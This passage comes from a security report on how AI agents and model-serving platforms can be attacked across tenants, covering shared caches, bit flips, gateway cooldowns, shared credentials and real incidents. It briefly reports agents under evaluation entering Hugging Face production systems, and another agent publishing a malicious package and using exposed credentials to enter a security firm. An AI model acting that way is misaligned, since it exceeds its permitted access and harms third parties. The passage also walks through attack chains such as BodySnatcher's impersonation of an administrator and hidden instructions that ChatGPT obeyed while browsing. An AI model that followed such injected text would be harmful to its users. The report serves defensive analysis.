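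The outer caches can also mix up customised models. Providers often adapt one base model for several tenants with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. The three connectors left out the adapter's identity too, so a request using one adapter could receive keys and values computed with another. Song and colleagues trained two adapters to label reviews in opposite ways. When one adapter received the other's cached results, its accuracy on 100 short reviews fell from 94% to 64%.

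In this case, one tenant's customisation changed another's answers by accident, so it was not manipulation. Someone who could train an adapter on the same service might be able to cause such errors deliberately, but the study did not test that.

The problem also depends on the software version. In SGLang, another program for running models, release 0.5.8.post1 reused 1,024 tokens across two salts. Release 0.5.20 kept the salts separate in both the inner and outer caches, but it could still reuse old results after someone replaced an adapter's weights without changing the adapter's name or location.

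Song and colleagues fixed the connectors by adding the salt, adapter and model version to the outer cache's labels. Retrieval time changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs, but storage grew because the cache kept more versions of the same text. They also built a checker that changes one setting at a time while keeping the text fixed, and reports when the label doesn't change. The checker would help operators who combine vLLM with LMCache, one of the three connectors, because vLLM's own salt would not be enough to separate their tenants.

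### Faults in shared memory

An attacker might also change a stored block without sending any text to the model. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. If a bit flipped in a KV block of instructions that many users share, every request using that block would read the altered value. vLLM keeps one copy of each such block and does not check whether its contents have changed.

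Yamamoto and Matsuura studied the possible effects in April 2026 by flipping bits with software. They tried all 16 bit positions in the number format that vLLM normally uses for these blocks. At 13 positions, the answers stayed coherent but often changed. Most flips that produced nonsense were at one position, where a flip can turn an ordinary number into an enormous one. The flips affected only requests that shared the altered block, and the effect did not fade over the next 100 requests.

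A changed answer can still be correct. In November, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) measured how often a bit flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives the results for one of the bit positions where a flip leaves answers coherent.

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that caused an error |
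|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

On the multiple-choice questions, changing only which requests the server processed together made 1.5% of answers wrong, so part of the 3.8% may reflect answers that were already unstable. Most errors were on questions the model sometimes got wrong anyway. In a separate test, the model had instructions to refuse medical questions, and 11 of 30 flips led it to add a medical claim after refusing. All 11 cases came from two of the 100 questions.

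The attacker cannot choose which answers become wrong or control their content, so the attack is closer to disruption than to steering. It also gives the attacker no access to anyone's data. The affected users could belong to different organisations if they shared the instructions and the cache had no salt to separate them.

Both studies simulated every flip in software. A real attack would need several steps, and researchers have shown only some of them:

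- **Finding out whether the target text is in the cache.** Researchers have done this by timing responses.
- **Flipping a bit in graphics memory.** Researchers have done this on physical GDDR6 memory, including at two of the three bit positions in the November study.
- **Flipping a bit in a KV cache.** A study called CacheTrap did this on a physical RTX A6000 graphics card, in the short-lived cache of a single request.
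- **Hitting a long-lived block that many requests share.** Nobody has shown this on physical hardware. The measured effects on other users' answers come from the software simulations.

The attacker would also need to share a graphics card with the victim's service, without hardware partitioning between them. Memory error correction, which some cloud providers leave off, would make most flips detectable. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, researchers have not shown Rowhammer flips on graphics cards with HBM, a different type of memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers and proposed a fix, which the maintainers declined because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

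The proposed repair computes a checksum, a fingerprint of the stored numbers, when vLLM saves a block, and verifies the checksum before each use. It caught all 120 simulated flips without a false alarm. The researchers found no measurable slowdown, but they tested one request at a time on a machine where the processor and graphics chip share memory. On other machines, the extra copying could take longer. A checksum would not stop HijackKV, because the service itself computes the harmful numbers and the fingerprint would match them.

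### Blocking another tenant at the gateway

Tenants with separate caches can still affect each other through a shared gateway, the program that receives their requests and sends them to a model. A gateway gives each tenant its own key and usage limit, but often sends everyone's requests to the same group of model servers. If a server returns an error, the gateway may stop using it for a period called a cooldown. When all tenants share one cooldown record, an error that one tenant causes can make the server unavailable to everyone.

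*Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this in LiteLLM, a widely available gateway. In the first, a tenant exceeds its own limit and then sends more requests naming servers that another tenant uses. LiteLLM rejects these requests without contacting the servers, but still records the failures against them. Two rejected requests were enough to push the other tenant onto a backup server. The attacker has to know the servers' identifiers, which the researchers supplied in the test.

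In the second, the attacker stays within its own limit but uses up the capacity that all tenants share. When the servers return "too many requests" errors, LiteLLM puts those servers into cooldown, which can continue after they have recovered. In one test, the servers answered direct requests three, six and nine seconds after the attacker stopped, while LiteLLM still refused the victim's requests.

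The attack mainly disrupts the victim's service, because the victim loses access or gets a backup, which may run a different model or be in another region. In one test, the attacker sent 14 requests, within its limit of 15 a minute, and LiteLLM moved the victim's requests from a server labelled as American to one labelled as European. A company that must keep its data in one region would then have to choose between breaking that rule and losing service.

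When an application combines several models' answers, an attacker can change the result by blocking some of them. The researchers set up a vote among five participants on nine multiple-choice questions, with one participant, the attacker, always voting for option A. Blocking the other four changed the result to A on all eight questions where another option had won, including five that the group had answered correctly. Requiring at least three votes prevented this, but left the group unable to answer any of the nine questions.

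The attacker does not read anything in these tests. The boundary an attack could cross depends on the operator. The University of Minnesota, for example, uses LiteLLM with separate keys for its teams, so an attack there could cross between the university's teams. If a company sells access through a gateway, an attack could cross between unrelated customers.

Gao and colleagues tested a repair for each path. For the first, they checked where each error came from, which stopped rejected requests from affecting the servers' records. For the second, they gave each tenant its own cooldown after a "too many requests" error but kept shared cooldowns for other server faults. In five pairs of runs, victim requests sent to a backup after the main servers had recovered fell from 54 of 60 to none.

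Separate cooldowns have a drawback when a server really is overloaded, because each tenant has to discover the overload for itself. With 64 tenants sending requests at once, the median number of attempts to reach the servers rose from 15 to 209. In normal operation with 16 tenants, the median response time rose from about 19 to 25 milliseconds. Shortening everyone's cooldown also restored the victim's access, but it let the attacker return just as quickly.

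## What happens when agents share a runtime or a platform credential?

Agents can also affect each other through parts of a platform that have little to do with the model. Anyone who takes control of a shared runtime may control every agent that runs there. If the platform authenticates every customer with the same secret, or accepts a credential without checking which customer it belongs to, an outsider can pose as a legitimate caller.

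Researchers have found weaknesses of both kinds in agent services from Google, ServiceNow and Microsoft. None of the published attacks relied on instructions hidden in something an agent read, so a model that perfectly resisted indirect prompt injection would not have stopped them.

### One runtime for every agent in a project

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) gives the full account of the flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's chatbot platform. Developers guide the chatbot's conversations with "playbooks", which can include short Python programs called Code Blocks that might check a user's input or contact another service. Google runs this code in a container. Within a Google Cloud project, all agents that used Code Blocks shared one container, which the customer could not inspect or configure.

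The attacker needed permission to update a single agent's playbooks. Playbooks script conversations, but they can also contain code, so this permission let the attacker run programs in the shared environment. Those programs could change system files, including the one that ran every agent's Code Blocks. Varonis replaced that file with a version that could copy conversations to an outside server and make an agent reply with any text the attacker chose.

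Suppose a bank had two agents with Code Blocks in one project, one for branch opening hours and one for card payments. A contractor with permission to edit only the opening-hours agent could have read customers' conversations with the payments agent and made it ask them to re-enter their passwords. The customers would have had no way to tell that the model had not written the request.

The attacker could read and steer other agents, but only those in the same customer's project. Varonis tested the attack in its own project and did not reach another customer's agents. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) notes that someone without an account could not have carried out the attack. The likely attacker was therefore an insider, or someone who had taken over an insider's account.

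Varonis found two more weaknesses in the same environment. The environment had open access to the internet and was outside the security perimeter that Google lets customers draw around their cloud services to stop data from leaving. It could also reach the metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine gets its credentials. The credentials Varonis obtained there belonged to a Google service account with few permissions, so they were of little use to an attacker.

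Varonis reported the main flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google Cloud says it has "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers do not need to do anything. Varonis also knows of no attacks, but says that it and Google recommend checking past playbook updates for anything suspicious. The check is worthwhile because Google's logs did not record that the file had been replaced, and an attacker could have restored the original Code Block to make the agent look normal.

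Dialogflow CX had other flaws that let people with limited roles gain power over a whole project. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes one that let anyone who could edit an agent's webhooks (its connections to outside services) use Google's own access token to manage resources across the project. Google fixed it in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes another, which Google patched in March 2026, where a user with certain roles could potentially take over a project by importing a malicious playbook. A company that needed to keep two agents apart would have been safer putting them in separate projects than relying on permissions for each agent.

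### The permissions an agent gets by default

Access to the metadata service matters much more when the machine's identity has broad permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found both in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and hosting agents.

For *Double Agents*, Unit 42 researchers deployed their own agent, and Google automatically gave it a Google-managed service account. The researchers had built the agent with a tool that fetched this account's credentials from the metadata service, and they used those credentials to act as the account. By default, the account could list and read every file in the project's cloud storage. A company's agent for answering questions about one folder of product manuals could therefore have read the company's payroll files too, if they were in the same project.

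An attacker would first have to control an agent in the project. They could deploy one with a stolen account, or publish a useful-looking agent and wait for a company to install it. The researchers used the stolen credentials to read data, but the only customer data they could reach was in one customer's project.

The credentials gave access to some of Google's own resources as well as the customer's. Unit 42 used them to download private container images that ordinary customer accounts could not open. These images hold the packaged software from which Google builds its agent service. The team also found deployment files that named some of Google's internal projects and storage areas, but it could not open the one storage area it tried.

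Being able to change the container images would have been far more serious, because a malicious image might have reached other customers' agents. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service account from altering production images. The Vertex findings are therefore evidence of excessive permissions within a project and of a leak from the provider, but they do not show that one customer could attack another.

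Unit 42 also criticised the scopes on the agent's credentials, which list the Google services a credential may be used with. The scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. The agent still could not read anyone's email without a separate permission, which Google does not grant by default. If an administrator granted that permission too broadly, the scopes would not limit the damage.

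Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, limited to the permissions the agent needs. Google has since changed the deployment process, and Unit 42 says its original code may no longer work. Unit 42 reports no attacks by anyone else and quotes no statement from Google about such attacks.

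The recommended replacement should work well for customers who use it, but those who never read the new documentation still face the old risk, as with ServiceNow's response to the ticket test. Google has some reason to grant access in advance, because an agent that cannot read anything is not much use and Google cannot know which files it will need. But it could start each agent with no file access and ask the customer to choose some files.

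An attack on an Azure customer shows how much harm over-broad permissions can do, although no AI agent's identity was involved. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, an attacker that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 took over two service principals, Azure's equivalent of service accounts. The attacker explored the victim's systems with one for about 15 hours and used the other to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of the targeted accounts were lost. The second service principal's roles allowed these deletions, so Azure treated them as authorised. Resource locks, which block deletion even by someone with permission, saved some of the data.

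### One secret for every customer

ServiceNow gives each customer its own instance, a separate copy of the software with its own users and records, but it had put the same credential in all of them. Aaron Costello, who also ran the ServiceNow ticket test, discovered this weakness and called the resulting attack BodySnatcher.

AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* explains how the vulnerability worked. ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack, so employees can order equipment or report a problem without logging in to ServiceNow. It must check whether the program is allowed to send messages and which employee is writing. The program supplies a secret to prove that it is allowed. ServiceNow can then automatically link the writer to an employee's account.

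When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it gave them the same secret in every instance. Anyone who learned the secret could use it at any customer where the connections were active. The connections also identified employees by email address alone, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity. An outsider who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

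AppOmni considers the risk from these two mistakes alone "relatively minimal". Virtual Agent could only follow conversations that a developer had laid out in advance. At worst, the outsider could write to a company's support staff in someone else's name, but would not see their replies.

The risk became serious because one of ServiceNow's internal conversation flows could start AI agents. It would run any active agent that the impersonated user was allowed to use, even if the company had never made that agent available in a chat. ServiceNow shipped its customers an example agent that could create records in any table and had the same identifier in every instance. Costello, posing as an administrator, told this agent to create a new user and make that user an administrator. Costello then reset the new user's password and logged in with full control of the instance.

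The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see these requests but sent approvals anyway, and the agent accepted them. After the ticket test, AppOmni had recommended requiring such approvals, but in BodySnatcher the impostor who gave the order also approved it. AppOmni says requiring a second proof of identity to link accounts would have stopped the attack before it reached an agent.

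The attacker was outside the organisation and did not need a ServiceNow account. They steered the victim's agent into creating an administrator account, which also let them read or delete the victim's data. One ServiceNow customer could have attacked another in the same way.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. ServiceNow's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts, but customers that host their own have to install the update. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* repeats a warning that unpatched systems remain at risk. ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers, according to Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability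 CVE-2025-12420* (2026).

The fix covers only the connections and the agent that ServiceNow supplied. AppOmni warns that customers may have built other connections that accept an email address as proof of identity, or equally powerful agents. It advises them to review new agents before use and switch off old ones, because BodySnatcher could reach any active agent.

### Valid tokens from any organisation

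Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates faults in a company's Azure systems and can run commands there. Callers had their own credentials, but the service did not check which organisation each caller came from.

Yanir Tsarimi of the security firm Enclave found that outsiders could watch Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent work. Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) explains that the agent sent a live record of its activity through a hub. Connecting required a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, but Microsoft had set up the service so that an account at any organisation could get one. The hub checked that the token was genuine and meant for this service, but not whether the caller belonged to the organisation that owned the agent, and it sent every event to everyone connected.

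A stranger with an Entra account needed only the agent's web address, which Enclave says was predictable. They could then read employees' requests, the agent's answers and reasoning, the commands it ran and the results. In Enclave's test environment, a routine task returned credentials for live web applications.

This attack crossed the boundary between unrelated organisations, but the attacker could only read. The agent's behaviour did not change, so this was a data leak and not manipulation in the sense used here. An eavesdropper who saw credentials could still have used them to alter the victim's applications without going through the agent.

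Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April, gives the flaw the number CVE-2026-32173 and a score of 8.6. It rates the effect on confidentiality as high and lists no effect on integrity or availability, which fits Enclave's account. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft lists the flaw as not exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in the assessment it added to Microsoft's catalogue entry.

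Customers cannot confirm this themselves because, according to Tsarimi, an eavesdropper left no trace they could see. Enclave advises organisations that used the agent before its general release on 10 March 2026 to assume that outsiders may have been watching, and to review any credentials that passed through it. Replacing those credentials takes little effort compared with the damage an outsider could do with them.

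Narrower permissions would have helped only partly. Microsoft recommends giving the agent read-only access for investigations, and permission to make changes only where the customer has approved repairs. This limits what a manipulated agent could break, but an eavesdropper could still have seen whatever the agent read.

#### The later privilege flaw

In August 2026, Microsoft disclosed a different flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-62830. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it, in a single sentence, to a missing authorisation check that let an attacker with some access gain more. Its severity score is 9.9, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker might therefore have been able to steer or disrupt something, whereas the first flaw only let them watch.

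Microsoft's description is too brief to show whether the attacker could reach another customer's agent, so the two flaws together do not establish that a stranger could give orders to any company's SRE Agent. Microsoft had already repaired the second flaw centrally, according to *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Microsoft Azure* (2026), a bulletin from the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC). Microsoft's score lists working attack code as unproven, which does not rule out that someone used the flaw.

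### How much did the agents add?

| Case | Access the attacker needed | Boundary crossed | Effect | Underlying flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue Agent | Permission to edit one agent | Between agents in one customer's project | Read and steered | Shared system files that any agent's code could change |
| Vertex AI | Control of one agent in the project | From the agent to the rest of the project, and from customer to provider | Read | Broad default permissions |
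| BodySnatcher | The shared secret and an email address | Into an organisation from outside | Steered, then full control | One secret for all customers, and no proof of identity |
| Azure SRE Agent, April | Any Entra account and the agent's address | Between organisations | Read | No check on the caller's organisation |
| Azure SRE Agent, August | An account with some privileges | Not public | Not public | Missing authorisation check |

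All of these underlying flaws existed in software long before companies began to use AI agents, and cloud services without agents still have them. The Dutch bulletin, for example, lists eight Azure flaws with scores above 9. Only one concerns an agent, and the others are in services such as databases and identity systems.

CosmosEscape, a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service, involved both a shared runtime and a platform credential. According to The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026), researchers at the security firm Wiz used a specially written query on their own database to run code on a gateway that served many customers. There they found a signing key they could use to get the main access key for any customer's account, which allows both reading and writing.

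This attack could have reached more organisations' data than Rogue Agent or the Vertex AI flaw, even though no agent took part. Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025 and had removed the platform-wide key by July 2026. It says it found no unauthorised activity beyond Wiz's tests. Whether or not an agent is involved, the reach of such an attack depends mainly on what the stolen credential gives access to.

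The agent seems to have contributed least to the attack in the Vertex AI case, since any program running under the same service account could have read the same files. Rogue Agent let the attacker pose as a trusted participant in a conversation, which is useful for collecting passwords, but someone who takes over a company's login page can collect them too.

BodySnatcher is the clearest case of an agent making an attack worse, because AppOmni assessed the same impersonation with and without one. An outsider could send misleading messages to support staff without an agent, but could take over the instance with one. Part of the danger would have existed with any automated tool that had permission to create records, but the agent could also work out the steps from a request in ordinary English. To make the new user an administrator, it needed an identifier that ServiceNow generated during the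 attack and Costello could not see. The agent had the identifier because it had just created the user, so it filled it in.

Eavesdropping through the first SRE Agent flaw was more valuable because the agent gathered information in one place. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the financial infrastructure company SIX Group, told Network World that an ordinary flaw usually exposes one set of data, while an operations agent brings together logs, source code, commands and sometimes credentials. Hagenah compared the flaw to "watching a privileged operator think out loud", but said it did not automatically give an attacker control of the victim's systems.

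A flaw in Entra Connect Health, a Microsoft monitoring service with no agent in it, exposed much less. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) reports that outsiders could read other organisations' technical contact addresses and some configuration details, but no passwords or tokens. The main danger was that they could use these details to write convincing phishing emails. Attackers did exploit this flaw, however. Microsoft introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went undetected for more than three months, until 9 November. Microsoft then investigated, found the unauthorised access and warned the affected customers, so a provider can sometimes find evidence that its customers cannot see.

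## Has this happened outside research demonstrations?

Criminals have aimed prompt injections at other people's AI tools, and they have stolen data from hundreds of organisations by abusing the access those organisations gave to connected software. But none of the best-documented incidents up to early December 2026 clearly involves an attacker steering another tenant's agent and a victim confirming the resulting damage.

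### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about these attacks ranges from controlled experiments to reports from victims, and each grade supports different conclusions.

| Grade | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | An attack works, and how often under chosen conditions | Whether real services have those conditions |
| Demonstration on a live product | A weakness existed in real software on a certain date | Whether anyone except the researchers used it |
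| Attempt seen in the wild | Someone with no research purpose is trying | Whether the attempt worked |
| Confirmed harm to a victim | Someone lost data, money or service | Whether a manipulated agent caused the loss |

Most of the memory and cache studies are laboratory experiments. They are the best source of success rates, because researchers can run the same task with and without the attack. But the researchers also set the conditions, such as a memory that holds only a stranger's login, or an attacker who has a copy of the victim's model.

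The ServiceNow, GitHub and Check Point attacks were demonstrations on live products. Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking* describes similar tests of ChatGPT by the security firm Tenable in 2025. Tenable hid instructions in places such as blog comments, and ChatGPT followed them while browsing. Some instructions could be saved in its long-term memory and expose the user's private information in later sessions. An outsider could therefore steer a user's agent and read that user's data, but the tests involved no second tenant. OpenAI had fixed only some of the problems by the time Tenable published, so the tests showed a risk to people using the product, but they could not show whether criminals had found the same weaknesses.

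A case can be solid proof of harm and still say little about manipulation. The largest theft involving a chat product is an example.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is a chat tool that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses connected it to their Salesforce records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another on a user's behalf without the user's password.

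In August 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that an attacker it calls UNC6395 had used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems. The thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems. Google counted more than 700 organisations that might be affected, and Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were among those that confirmed their data had been stolen. The attacker also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts, so Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

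Salesloft, drawing on an investigation by Mandiant, says the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment, and took the tokens from there. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

The attacker crossed between organisations and read data. As in the confused deputy cases, the permission checks worked correctly, because each customer had given Drift this access. But the attacker used the tokens directly and didn't need to manipulate a chatbot, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented the attack.

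The theft shows how much access a single connected product can accumulate. Manipulating the chatbot on one company's website would normally have exposed only that company's records, whereas the tokens Salesloft stored gave access to hundreds of companies at once. An attacker who can steal the tokens has little reason to manipulate the chatbot.

### Injections on public web pages

In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for attempted manipulation in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The security firm Sophos summarises the study in an article for SC Media. Google found several kinds of prompt injection, including harmless pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, and attempts to make an agent send out data. The number of malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

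At that pace the number would triple in a year, but two measurements do not establish a trend, and a percentage does not show how many attempts there were at the start. The study also counted only text on pages and did not count the agents that obeyed it. Someone who writes a hostile page may never learn whether any agent read it.

Common Crawl collects pages that anyone can open, so it misses the booking notes, support tickets, sales leads and shared memories where attacks between tenants could appear. The web page counts are therefore best read as evidence that people outside research now write instructions for other people's agents. The Sophos article calls the threat "still mostly theory" because its best-known examples come from researchers.

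### What incident responders have recorded

The nearest thing to a confirmed case comes from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for its customers. In March 2026 it responded to incidents linked to a group called UNC6780, or TeamPCP. According to Help Net Security, the group stole credentials for AI services and proprietary AI data, and its techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models.

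These incidents had a real attacker and real victims, and they crossed between organisations. The attacker read data and tried to steer the victims' AI tools. However, the group also compromised software that other organisations depended on, which can expose credentials without any help from a model. The published summary leaves open whether an assistant obeyed the injected text and whether any of the stolen data left that way. (Mandiant's test in which an assistant copied repositories to an outside account was a demonstration for a customer, not one of these incidents.)

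A month earlier, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had found malicious add-ons, called skills, for the OpenClaw agent system. They looked like ordinary automation packages but contained backdoors and information-stealing programs. Their publishers targeted strangers who used the same agent software, so the attempts crossed between unrelated account holders, and the add-ons could have read data. However, once someone installed an add-on, its code could do the damage whether or not it misled the model.

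#### The third-quarter review

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, reviewed AI incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026. SC Media, in partnership with OWASP, published a summary that highlights three kinds of incident.

In two incidents, AI agents harmed other organisations, but no tenant had manipulated them. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker was involved. In the other incident, an agent that Anthropic was evaluating published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials exposed there to enter a security company's infrastructure.

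The review also covers two waves of self-spreading malware from May and June. The first compromised more than 170 software packages, and OpenAI confirmed that the malware had reached two employees' devices and taken a limited amount of credential material. The second put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. The malware used the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

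That detail comes close to manipulation through a shared channel. If an assistant loads a configuration file whenever someone opens a project, an attacker who changes that file in a shared repository may influence other people's assistants until the change is removed. The malware moved between organisations and read credentials. But according to the summary, the files created opportunities for malicious code to keep running, which could happen without the model making any decision.

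### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The security company Dragos found a different kind of exposure by setting a trap. Many developers send requests through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference providers, the companies whose servers run the models. A prompt may therefore pass through several organisations, and an agent's prompt can contain anything in its context window.

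Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as unique web addresses and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it revealed which prompt someone had read. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could also identify the model, router and privacy setting involved. Dragos traced about 2,000 prompt routes, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify.

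Between July and November 2026, attackers stole data from three providers. In the largest case, they took a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They stole every request that Dragos sent in those periods, including some that the provider rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as the provider received them. In the other two cases, some of the stolen prompts carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them.

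Some people read the prompts without breaking in. Sellers on an open marketplace for model access offered low prices, switched on ordinary logging and kept what customers sent. Someone on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand. According to KBY Technologies, Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened the planted links in over half of the prompts its models received from July to October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked for no data collection or no retention.

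Dragos sells supply-chain security, so it benefits from a finding like this. But an attempt to log in with a secret that existed in only one prompt is hard to explain unless someone read the prompt. OpenRouter also took the results seriously, although they were bad for its business. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter said the tests showed no breach of its own systems.

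ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, a Spanish-language report, summarises what three providers said had gone wrong:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for a code repository, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts.
- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that handled requests from OpenRouter.
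- Novita said that it had sent some requests to another company by mistake for more than five months.

ENTER.CO identifies these as the three providers that OpenRouter removed. But OpenRouter had not named the three as of 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

In all these exposures, outsiders read another organisation's information but did not change any agent's behaviour, so this was not manipulation in the sense used here. Together AI's coding agent also seems to have made its mistake without anyone inducing it. The harm to ordinary customers is a strong inference, because the planted prompts went through the same systems as real requests and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied both, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

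None of the three breached providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them. If Dragos had not planted the secrets, these breaches might never have become public. Manipulation would be even harder to catch this way, because an agent giving a customer a false answer doesn't set off an alarm as a thief trying a planted key does.

### How much does the lack of reports prove?

A successful manipulation becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to the agent and discloses it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of these steps happens 30% of the time. The public would then hear about 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of successful attacks. If there had been ten independent attacks, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.973¹⁰, or about 76%. If there had been 100, it would be about 6%. On these numbers, a lack of public reports is compatible with a handful of successful attacks but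 would be surprising if there had been many.

Noticing an attack depends on logs that customers often lack. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes several organisations whose Amazon accounts criminals had hijacked to run language models. Amazon's default logs left out prompts and outputs, and none of the organisations had turned on full logging, so they could not see what the criminals had asked for. When the provider runs the service, the relevant logs may exist only on the provider's side. An eavesdropper on the Azure SRE Agent, for instance, left no trace that the customer could see.

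Tracing the damage to an agent is difficult even with logs. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article on responding to AI incidents, notes that a compromised model leaves no clean record of tampering and that its altered outputs can look like normal variation. It adds that a customer's contract with an AI vendor may not cover help with an investigation. A hotel manager who receives a wrong figure from an agent will probably assume the model made a mistake, and will usually be right.

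Vendors often decide what to disclose. When Google, ServiceNow or Microsoft says it knows of no attacks through a flaw, it is assessing its own product using records that outsiders cannot check. The statement may well be true, and Microsoft did report the attacks on Entra Connect Health when it found them. But "no known exploitation" is much stronger evidence when the vendor kept detailed logs and searched them than when its logs could not have recorded the attack.

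Security companies such as AppOmni, Dragos and Sophos have the opposite incentive, because they sell protection and alarming discoveries bring them customers. They also choose what to publish, and are unlikely to announce failed attempts to hijack an agent. Published demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to how many products are vulnerable. They are more reliable about individual flaws, particularly where the vendor has confirmed and fixed the problem.

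### Do attackers have easier routes?

Reports may also be scarce because attacks are rare. There is good evidence that criminals get much of what they want from AI systems without manipulating an agent.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, reports that someone was searching for AI keys with software that gave a false name. The researcher helps to run a small network of decoy servers holding files that appear to contain cloud credentials, and receives an alert if a thief tries one at Amazon. Permiso Security set a similar trap in 2024 by deliberately leaking a key on GitHub. Someone picked it up within minutes and used it to run a chatbot service, with more than 75,000 successful requests in two days.

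Amazon found a larger campaign in the autumn of 2026. For about a month, attackers used AI agents to search the internet for exposed AI applications, steal the keys stored in them and check which ones worked, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the search. The targets included gateways such as LiteLLM, where one break-in can expose accounts with several model providers. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists the weaknesses the attackers exploited, including default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files.

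This campaign was designed to read other organisations' keys. Amazon recovered the attackers' records, which named hundreds of targets, but warned that not every target had been breached. The attackers used their own agents and did not need to manipulate anyone else's.

A stolen key is also more dependable than a planted instruction, so a criminal who can choose between them will usually use the key. The key works until its owner cancels it, while an agent may never read the instruction, may ignore it, or may have no way to send the results back.

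A company can change its default passwords and remove keys from public files, but it may not be able to stop accepting enquiries from strangers. ForcedLeak needed only a web form, and sending the same text to a thousand companies would have taken little more effort than sending it to one. UNC6780 was already using prompt injection alongside older methods in March 2026. If other groups do the same, the first well-documented victims will probably be organisations whose agents read text from the public, hold valuable data and can send it where outsiders can read it.

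## Does it help to take the choice of tenant away from the agent?

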